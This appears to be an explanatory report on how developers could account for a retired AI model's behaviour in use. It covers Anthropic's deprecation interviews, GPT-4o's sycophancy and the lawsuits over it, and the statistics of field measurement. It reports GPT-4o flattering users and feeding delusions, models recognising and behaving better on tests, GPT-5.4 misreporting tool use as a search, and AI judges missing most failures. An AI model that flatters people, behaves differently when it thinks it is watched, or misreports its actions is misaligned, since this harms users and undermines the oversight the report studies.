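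### The debate over the interviews

Anthropic concedes that interviews are an imperfect way to learn a model's preferences. A model's answers can depend on the context, whether it treats the interview as genuine, and how much it trusts the company.

Some commentators sympathetic to the policy doubted that Anthropic's own interviews would draw representative answers from its models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* called the policy a set of excellent first steps beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, and collected other people's reactions. Thebes wanted trusted outsiders to conduct some of the interviews, because recent Claude models are more reserved with Anthropic's staff. Janus thought Sonnet 3.6's neutral answers were predictable and unrepresentative. In Janus's experience, the model avoids confusing or uncomfortable subjects and expresses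 strong preferences for continuity only after building a relationship with someone. Mowshowitz was not convinced that outsiders get more authentic answers, since a user can also steer the model into being more expressive than it otherwise would be. He favoured collecting many conversations from inside and outside the company.

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, supported archiving the weights but called two of Anthropic's four reasons "bizarre science fiction". He also objected that models have no information about their own development, use or deployment. Janus replied that the training data alone contains plenty of relevant information, and Mowshowitz added that an interviewer can give the model whatever information it lacks.

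Willison's objection matters most to anyone who wants to know how a model behaved in use, and Mowshowitz's answer does not really address it. A model does not retain its conversations with millions of users. If Anthropic tells the model about its deployment, the model's answers are reactions to Anthropic's account and not independent evidence of what happened. They may still be useful for Anthropic's intended purposes, such as finding out how models respond to the prospect of replacement.

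The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, accepted most of the case for keeping old models but objected to one of Anthropic's reasons. He argued that if a company has to adopt a policy for fear of how its AI will react to the opposite policy, it should not have built that AI. He also thought Anthropic should not have made an unconditional promise, because a model might turn out, months after release, to be extremely dangerous. Keeping its weights might then be reckless, since someone could steal them or an AI could copy them out. A reader suggested storing such weights offline for a limited period so that researchers could work out what had gone wrong.

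The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* was harsher about the newsletter. Critics argued that vulnerable people already tend to attribute consciousness to chatbots, and that a company encourages this, partly for publicity, when it writes officially about its models' wellbeing and preferences. The criticism has some force given what happened with GPT-4o, but so far no one has observed the newsletter harming users.

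Almost all of this debate was about the interviews and the weights, with very little attention to the analysis of the deployment, which could be the most useful part for the public.

### Eight retirements

Anthropic retired eight models from its own API between the November 2025 commitment and the end of November 2026. The dates come from Anthropic's deprecations page as of 3 December 2026.

| Model | Deprecated | Retired | Public material from the retirement process |
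|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | Interview excerpts |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | None found |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 19 December 2025 | 19 February 2026 | None found |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | None found |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | None found |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | None found |
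| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | None found |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | None found |

Anthropic's page contains no report on any of the eight, and two web searches in early December 2026 found none. The searches did not cover Anthropic's Transparency Hub or the system cards of its later models, so a retrospective passage could exist there.

None of this shows that Anthropic has broken its promise. It had deprecated Opus 3 and Sonnet 3.7 before making that promise, so on a strict reading neither needed a report, although the company chose to apply the process to Opus 3. Anthropic should by now have both an interview and an analysis for each of the other six models, and for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which it has deprecated but not yet retired. Only Anthropic can confirm whether it does.

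### The public record on GPT-4o

Much of what outsiders know about GPT-4o comes from OpenAI, and much of the rest comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved* reprints the Journal's article from the week OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. The table lists the main events before the removal, who disclosed each one, and whether it concerned GPT-4o or ChatGPT as a whole.

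| Date | Event | Who disclosed it, and when | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Release | OpenAI, at the time | GPT-4o |
| 25 to 29 April 2025 | OpenAI issues and withdraws an update that flatters users | OpenAI, by 2 May 2025 | One version of GPT-4o |
| August 2025 | OpenAI admits that the model had missed signs of delusion and dependency | OpenAI, that month | GPT-4o |
| August 2025 | OpenAI replaces the model with GPT-5, then restores it for paying users | OpenAI, at the time | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
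| 27 October 2025 | Estimates of how many users show signs of distress | OpenAI, that day | ChatGPT |
| Late October 2025 | Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledges harm to some users | Altman, in a livestream | GPT-4o |
| 29 January 2026 | Withdrawal announced; 0.1% of users choose the model each day | OpenAI, that day | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
| Before the withdrawal | Officials worry that they cannot contain harmful outcomes | People briefed on the decision, to the Journal, February 2026 | GPT-4o |

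### The sycophantic update

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. GPT-4o seems to have been prone to this partly because of how OpenAI trained it. People involved told the Journal that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers, then used their choices to train updates to the model. This training rewards answers that people like when they read them, which may not be the answers that serve them over months of conversation. The same people said staff credited GPT-4o with big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025.

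On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the problem obvious. Users on social media competed to draw absurd praise from the model. OpenAI began reversing the update three days later. By 29 April it had finished the rollback for free users and expected to finish it for paying users that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

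OpenAI then explained itself twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to change its training methods and the model's standing instructions to steer the model away from flattery. It also mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, a figure for the whole product. OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) quoted that passage and called the post "relatively thin". The Decoder reported more specifically that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' thumbs-up clicks.

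The second explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and described the danger more frankly. Besides flattering people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct. It also explained in detail how it makes and tests updates. In a second post, Willison (2025) praised this explanation and compared it to a good postmortem after a service outage.

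Of OpenAI's known publications, the second explanation is probably the closest to a post-deployment report on GPT-4o. But it covers only one version, which was in general use for about four days, while GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for 21 months. The Journal reported that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. If so, most of the sycophancy users saw came from versions that neither explanation covered.

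Outsiders cannot be sure which version OpenAI restored. According to the Journal, it was one from March 2025. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as the snapshot of 20 November 2024. OpenAI referred only to "an earlier version". Willison noted that the custom GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates by then, so a reader who knows the date of a conversation may still not know which model was used.

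The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* summarises New York Times reporting that an internal team at OpenAI had warned about sycophancy in a planned update, and that management overrode the warning because it gave priority to user engagement metrics. The summary does not identify the update. A developer's own account of a model ought to confirm or correct a claim this serious.

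### Admissions and estimates

In August 2025, shortly before it launched GPT-5, OpenAI admitted that "our 4o model fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", a passage Willison quoted on his blog. The admission was not limited to the April update, but OpenAI wrote only that there had been "instances" and didn't say how many or when.

The same month, the Journal analysed 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online since May 2023. It found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional or otherworldly claims to users who seemed to believe them, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The conversations span more than two years, including a year before GPT-4o existed. People also choose which conversations to post, so the share of troubling ones is weak evidence about private use.

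OpenAI had better data, and on 27 October it published estimates for ChatGPT as a whole. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. Software that sorts conversations at this scale makes mistakes, which can change the totals a great deal when the events are this rare.

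The estimates describe users, so even if they were exact, they would not show how often ChatGPT responded badly to a person in distress or made the distress worse. OpenAI also did not break them down by model. As part of a wider project involving more than 170 mental health experts, it did have clinicians compare models on test cases, and reported that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. This is useful evidence that the two models differ, but the rates come from tests that OpenAI deliberately made hard.

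Altman was more direct about GPT-4o in a livestream at about the same time, where questions from the model's admirers overwhelmed all the others. He said that some users loved it and that it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", then promised that paying adults would keep access for the time being. OpenAI kept the model on sale for another three and a half months after he acknowledged the harm. Some users would have called that the right decision. One man told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions, many of them asking OpenAI to keep the model. A fair retrospective would have to cover these benefits too.

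### Two explanations for the withdrawal

In its notice of 29 January 2026, which did not mention harm, OpenAI gave two reasons for withdrawing GPT-4o. It said that newer models now had the warmth and support for creative work that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

According to the people who spoke to the Journal, officials also said in internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because they found it difficult to contain its potential for harmful outcomes and preferred to move users to safer models. The Decoder repeated this, but its source was the Journal, so it is not separate confirmation.

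The two accounts are compatible, since low use makes a model easier to withdraw and worry about harm is a reason to withdraw it. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o only because few people used it, its history is of interest mainly to its fans. But if OpenAI withdrew it because its staff could not make it safe enough, other developers need to know what the staff tried and why it did not work, especially developers who train models on users' preferences in the same way.

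The 0.1% figure is also weaker evidence of fading interest than it looks, because most ChatGPT users could not have chosen GPT-4o by then. As the Journal pointed out, it was available only to people paying at least $20 a month, who had to pick it from a submenu for each new chat.

According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT's voice and image features used a base model similar to GPT-4o's and did not change when OpenAI removed the text model. OpenAI reasonably regards these as different models, but this means the name "GPT-4o" does not clearly separate the retired model from similar technology that stayed in ChatGPT.

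### What the lawsuits have added

Lawyers suing OpenAI told the Journal that their cases had pushed the company to act. When OpenAI announced the withdrawal, nearly a dozen suits centred on GPT-4o, according to Harrison Dupré's *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the model drew trusting users into delusions, self-harm and, in several cases, suicide, and OpenAI disputes these claims. In the best-known case, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that, to the extent that anything "caused" the harm, it was his misuse or unforeseeable use of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A spokeswoman called the situations in the lawsuits heartbreaking and said that OpenAI continued to improve how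 ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress.

A California judge brought the state cases together in early February 2026. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 cases and reported that Judge Stephen M. Murphy had paused them until a trial judge took over. The Journal counted 13. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reported at least 18 related suits by June. The court's order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), is named after the product. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, from a group that helped bring some of the suits, describes them as arising from GPT-4o.

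The difference in names matters because a plaintiff may have to show which model caused the harm. Kristie Carrier sued in June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice, who allegedly expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times between January 2024 and July 2025. GPT-4o did not exist for the first four months of that period, so an earlier model would have answered any such messages sent in those months. A federal ruling of 13 April 2026 misnames GPT-4o as "GPT-o4" in the passages quoted in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

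That ruling concerned Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate is suing in federal court and his mother's estate in state court, both alleging that the chatbot fed his delusions. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the federal case because of the state one. He refused because the question of whether the model encouraged self-harm is partly separate from whether it encouraged harm to others. He did not decide whether it had done either.

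According to complaints from November 2025, Altman learned that Google planned to present its Gemini model on 14 May 2024 and ordered GPT-4o's launch for the day before, which cut months of planned safety testing to one week. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's preparedness team later described the process as "squeezed". A developer's retrospective could settle this fairly quickly by listing the tests the company planned, the tests it ran and what the shortened tests missed.

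A company can cite a model's retirement in its defence, as OpenAI did in response to a case filed on 27 October 2026. The parents of Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old with severe epilepsy, allege that in January 2026 GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping her anti-seizure medicine in about 25 days. She died on or about 12 February, the day before OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it involved an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. OpenAI also said that newer models were better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. No court had ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's reply may reassure current users, but it does not show how often GPT-4o gave advice like this while it was in use.

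The suits have added many details to the public record, mostly from the users' own chat histories. A single conversation can be enough to prove that a failure was possible, but the suits, like other incident reports, don't establish how often failures happened. The same is true of the roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions collected by the Human Line Project, a victims' support group. Most involve GPT-4o, but it was also OpenAI's most widely used model for much of that time, so it would probably dominate such a list even if it were no worse than its rivals.

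OpenAI's own files are more likely to contain records of how often a failure happened and what its staff knew. The coverage consulted, which runs to 4 December 2026, mentions no trial date in the coordinated cases and no internal OpenAI document that a court has unsealed.

### State attorneys general

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, can demand documents before they go to court. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, 42 of them wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies in December 2025 about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, citing at least six deaths to which chatbots had allegedly contributed. The letter covered chatbots in general and asked for stronger safeguards and testing.

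By June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general had gone on to subpoena OpenAI alone. The subpoena covers advertising, data practices, the treatment of minors and the sycophancy of OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026). A spokesperson said in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) that OpenAI was cooperating and took the concerns seriously. This inquiry seems the most likely of those described here to obtain the history of GPT-4o's sycophancy from OpenAI's own records. But the answers would go to the attorneys general, and the public might see them only if a state later used them in court.

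On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that the company and its CEO, Sam Altman, ignored warnings from inside and outside the company, and marketed ChatGPT as safe while concealing serious risks (WUSF, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). On 14 October, eight more states sued, each in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed these suits (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others.

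Texas has also sued OpenAI. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reported OpenAI's response that it had worked with experts to improve ChatGPT and add safeguards, and that standards should apply to the whole industry, not one company. The safeguards include reminders to take breaks, links to crisis hotlines and a system that sends sensitive conversations to more cautious models. According to the press coverage, the states' cases are about ChatGPT as a whole rather than GPT-4o alone.

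The states' claims of deception depend on the difference between what OpenAI told the public and what it knew. A post-deployment safety report would include much the same comparison, which may be one reason a company facing lawsuits would hesitate to write it.

### What remains unanswered

The public record leaves these gaps in the answers to the five questions.

| Question | Claude Opus 3 | GPT-4o |
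|---|---|---|
| Versions, services and users | One snapshot with known dates; number of users unknown | Dates known; several versions in ChatGPT that outsiders cannot tell apart; total number of users unknown |
| How often expected problems occurred | Unanswered | Unanswered; the distress estimates cover all of ChatGPT and describe users |
| Unforeseen events | Unanswered for its period of use | Partly answered: OpenAI admits sycophancy and missed signs of delusion, but their extent is unknown |
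| Changes to safeguards, and why | Unanswered | Answered for the April 2025 update; unclear for the following nine months |
| What the developer still does not know | Anthropic admits the limits of its interviews and nothing further | Unanswered |

Anthropic could fill several of the gaps for Opus 3 by publishing the analysis it has promised to preserve. Paying users can still run the model, so outsiders could check at least part of what the company wrote.

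A future account of GPT-4o would be harder to check. The alias chatgpt-4o-latest gave developers the version used in ChatGPT, but OpenAI scheduled it for removal from its API on 17 February 2026, four days after it removed the model from ChatGPT. Developers can test dated snapshots of GPT-4o until 14 January 2027, but those are not necessarily the versions that the people in the lawsuits used.

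## How a model's behaviour in use can be measured

Suppose a developer wants to report that a particular snapshot of a retired model encouraged users' delusions in about 110 of every 100,000 conversations (an invented figure). To measure this rate, the developer has to keep records of conversations, draw a fair sample, identify the conversations in which the behaviour occurred, correct for errors in identifying them, and match each one to the version of the model used. To know how much the behaviour mattered, it also has to estimate what happened to people after the chat ended. If the developer makes a mistake at any of these steps, the resulting number will still look just as precise.

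### Why release tests cannot supply the number

Passing tests before release puts only an upper limit on a model's likely failure rate, although relying on those tests would be much simpler than measuring its behaviour in use. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests for some dangerous behaviour and the model never fails. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of 3,000 clean results in a row would be (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%. A rate just under 0.1% would still mean about a million failures in a billion conversations. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact version of this rule and notes that "a bound is not a measurement". The tests cannot show whether the model fails at close to the 0.1% limit, far less often, or never.

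More clean test results lower the upper bound on a model's failure rate, but ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million of them. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), for any limit on the number of tests, some failure rates are too low for a clean result to be useful evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers as failures will find more failures, which can make a rare problem common enough to measure.

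The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and often neither is true. Three thousand variations on forty questions provide much less evidence than three thousand unrelated questions. If none of the tests resembles a month of nightly conversations with a lonely user, a perfect score is no evidence of how the model behaves in such conversations.

Models can also often recognise a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real conversations. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. A model that can tell the difference may behave better when it classifies a conversation as a test.

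Testers also mostly look for failures they have already thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes limiting this problem by counting the types of failure seen exactly once. If many types have appeared only once, there are probably many more that nobody has seen. The method puts an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain one of these unseen types. But the bound applies only to sessions like those already sampled, and it doesn't indicate what the unseen failure will be.

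### Comparing predictions with real use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to predict, before a model's release, how often it would misbehave in use. They took recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model wrote the next answer. An AI grader checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. After the new model's release, the team ran the same grader on its real conversations and compared the results. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026.

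The predictions were fairly good. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of observed rates, and the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a problem became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on the same categories. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation did no better than simply assuming that each problem would stay as common as with the previous model, partly because many of them did.

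The team's least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was the rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and they think better engineering could remove most of those differences.

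For a post-deployment report, the observed rates are more useful than the predictions. OpenAI used the same method to measure how often each of several named, released models misbehaved in ordinary use. A developer that can do this to check its forecasts could presumably do it for a model it is about to retire.

### Keeping and sampling the conversations

A developer can only sample conversations it has kept. If it waits until a model is retired to start counting, it may already have deleted most of the older logs. It could avoid this by drawing a sample every week and saving the anonymised conversations, or at least the counts.

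Regular sampling matters because a model's rate of misbehaviour can change while it is on sale. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed between that model and the next. Updates to the standing instructions and other adjustments may explain some of this variation. Most users could no longer choose GPT-4o in its last month in ChatGPT, so a sample from that month would also be skewed, describing mainly the model's most devoted users.

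The developer also has to decide what to count, because the same events give different rates per message, per conversation and per user. OpenAI's distress estimates counted users. Williams and colleagues graded only the last answer in each conversation they sampled. This works for a false claim about a web search, but it would probably undercount harm that builds up, such as a delusion that a model encourages a little more each day.

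Measuring rare behaviours requires very large samples. If something happens once in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of a million will contain about ten cases, and a count of ten is consistent with a true average between about five and eighteen. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of a million would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. One solution is to sample risky conversations more heavily. A developer might take every conversation that mentions suicide and one in a thousand of the rest, then weight each group by its true share of traffic.

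### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Nobody can read a million conversations, so developers use a classifier, usually another AI model, to flag the ones that seem to contain the behaviour. Its accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate is p, the flagged share q consists of correct flags and false alarms:

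q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. For a rare behaviour, the result depends heavily on the classifier's specificity. The table shows this with invented numbers, for a classifier that flags 200 of 100,000 conversations (q = 0.2%) and has a sensitivity of 90%.

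| Specificity | Expected false alarms | Estimated real cases | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 222 | 0.22% |
| 99.9% | About 100 | 111 | 0.11% |
| 99.8% | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| 99.7% | About 300 | Below zero | Impossible |

With a specificity of 99.9%, about 100 of the 200 flags are false alarms. The other 100 are 90% of the real cases, so there were about 111 real cases. With a specificity of 99.8%, false alarms alone would account for all 200 flags, and the estimate drops to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) points out that the formula works only when the flagged share is at least as large as the false alarm rate, and sets the estimate to zero when the share is smaller. A zero of this kind means that the developer cannot distinguish the behaviour from the classifier's errors, so the behaviour may still have happened.

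A developer therefore needs to know the specificity very accurately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both kinds of accuracy from a calibration set of hand-labelled examples. The 3,000-test rule applies here too, so even if the classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 harmless conversations, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that its specificity is at least 99.9%.

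Some published calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used 94 negative examples to estimate a specificity of 96.8%, so its correction cannot estimate the rate of anything the classifier flags less than 3.2% of the time. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one set of film recommendations was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

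A classifier with low sensitivity causes the opposite problem: it misses real cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that monitored automated agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and no formula can recover a true rate from that. As a rough illustration, the paper estimates that if such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the classifier is weak, because it divides by a number close to zero.

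Staff could check 200 flagged conversations by hand. This would remove most of the false alarms, but the developer would still need to estimate how many cases the classifier missed. Staff would also have to read some of the most private conversations on the service.

Williams and colleagues report the rates their graders found, without this correction. OpenAI had already validated these graders, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they may be imperfect. Because the same graders produced the predicted and the observed rates, their mistakes could push both in the same direction. The close match shows that OpenAI can predict what its graders will flag, which is not quite the same as predicting how often the model misbehaves.

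### Matching conversations to a version

A developer can record which snapshot produced each answer and which standing instructions and filters were in place, but outsiders have to rely on what the company discloses. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied how far such disclosures would let an outsider connect a model in use to its developer's published safety tests. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, retirement policies and safety evaluations. They applied it to nine companies that sell access to their own models, and scored seven hosts on four other questions.

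One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the companies independently. A different rater might therefore give somewhat different total scores, which ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI out of 37. The zeros in the results are probably more reliable, because the researchers searched for counterexamples to each one.

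| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Includes a version or date in model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can fix to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets outsiders match the model being served to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
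| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 |

Anthropic is the partial exception because its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't identify the dated snapshots (such as gpt-5-2025-08-07) they came from. Even when a company names the snapshot it tested, customers have to trust that the API is serving the same one.

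Hosts make the matching harder. Microsoft's Azure service, unlike OpenAI's API, applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, so the same GPT-5 snapshot can behave differently on the two services. Some hosts also run models at reduced numerical precision to save money, which can change the models' answers. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, disclosed the precision it used for each model.

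Retirement dates also differ between platforms. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for when companies should disclose changes, and argue that the links between tested and deployed models are missing mostly because companies choose not to provide them. They point to the hosting service Replicate, which identifies each deployed version by a code computed from its contents, so a researcher can check whether it has changed since an evaluation. The argument is convincing for naming the tested snapshot, which a company could do in one line of text. It is weaker for proving which model an API serves, because outsiders cannot compute such a code without access to the weights.

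### Harm outside the conversation

A chat log may show that a model gave someone a dangerous schedule for stopping a medicine, but it usually does not show whether the person followed it. Some victims never use the model. A fraudster's conversation with a chatbot does not record who later loses money, and a job applicant may never learn that an AI system rejected them.

Stein and colleagues suggest surveying affected groups and combining the results with usage data and wider statistics, such as employment rates. Working out what the model caused is difficult because, among hundreds of millions of users, some will enter hospital in any given week whatever the chatbot tells them. Researchers would have to compare users with similar people who did not use the model or who used another version. Removing users' identities from the logs protects their privacy but makes it much harder to find out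 what happened to them afterwards.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which people who use or are affected by a particular AI product report bad experiences. The system's operator combines the reports, looks for patterns and acts on them. The operator could be the developer, a business customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a government agency or charity. An outside body would know less about the model and could not fix it, but it would not depend on the developer to look for problems or admit to them.

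Their approach is based on the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, in which officials look for conditions that appear unusually often after a particular vaccine. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination through individual cases. Later analysis of the reports helped show that the added risk was mainly in younger men.

Dai and colleagues think social media served as a crude version of such a system in April 2025, when users' complaints about GPT-4o's flattery spread quickly enough for OpenAI to withdraw the update. The flattery was funny and easy to demonstrate, and it affected almost everyone. Complaints about problems that affect few people or take months to develop are less likely to spread. Dai and colleagues also cite an analysis of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, which found that posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional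 support seemed to increase substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. A researcher could have noticed this almost as it happened, without access to OpenAI's data.

Like incident reports, these reports cannot show how often a problem occurs in use. Some people are also much more likely than others to file a report, and some problems are much more likely to be reported. If complaints double, the harm may have doubled, or a newspaper article may have prompted more people to complain. The reports are more useful for discovering problems that nobody was measuring, which the developer can then look for in its logs. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

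### What the developer cannot see

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The survey draws on 87 papers and three workshops with government staff and outside experts. It lists the problems that practitioners and researchers described, but does not measure how common or serious each one is.

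Measuring a model's behaviour in use is difficult partly because there are no widely trusted guidelines on what to monitor or how. Labelled examples for checking a classifier are often late, expensive or unavailable. Logs may be scattered across many machines. Some harms are spread so thinly across thousands of people that no single incident report would capture them.

Privacy limits how much even a willing developer can measure. Logs may contain personal data that the developer cannot legally share without consent, and its contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing the logs. Some customers buy access on zero-retention terms, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers. The provider can still run an automatic check on each answer as it goes out and keep a running total of the results, if the contract allows it. But it cannot later search those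 answers for a problem that the check did not cover.

The OpenAI study was careful, but its ChatGPT estimates cover only part of the product's use. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats (which do not appear in a user's history), business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, all API traffic and any conversation with an attached file. People who turn on a privacy setting before discussing something sensitive may behave quite differently from those who do not, and ChatGPT's behaviour in the excluded conversations could be better or worse than the study's rates suggest.

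The developer may have no logs for a model that other companies host or that people run themselves. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A field rate for such a model could cover only the hosts that agreed to take part.

A report can disclose these gaps by stating what share of use its figures cover. If a developer could examine 60% of a model's conversations and found the behaviour in 0.1% of those, it should report both numbers, because it has no evidence about the other 40%.

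### After the logs or the model are gone

Deleting the logs and retiring the model prevent different measurements. The table shows which measurements remain possible in each case. It assumes that a developer with access to the model has kept the weights.

| What remains | Still possible | No longer possible |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and model | All the measurements above, at least for the developer | Little, apart from what the logs never contained |
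| Logs only | Recount old cases with a better classifier; look for harms that nobody tracked at the time | Test the model on new prompts or try out a safeguard |
| Model only | Repeat old tests and run new ones | Calculate a new field rate, or find out what users asked and did |
| Neither | Study saved totals, saved answers and users' own copies of their chats | Calculate a new rate or properly check one that the developer published |

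Losing logs matters most when people recognise a harm late. If a developer deleted its 2024 conversations and kept only totals for categories such as violence and sexual content, it could not go back and count the cases in which the model encouraged a delusion.

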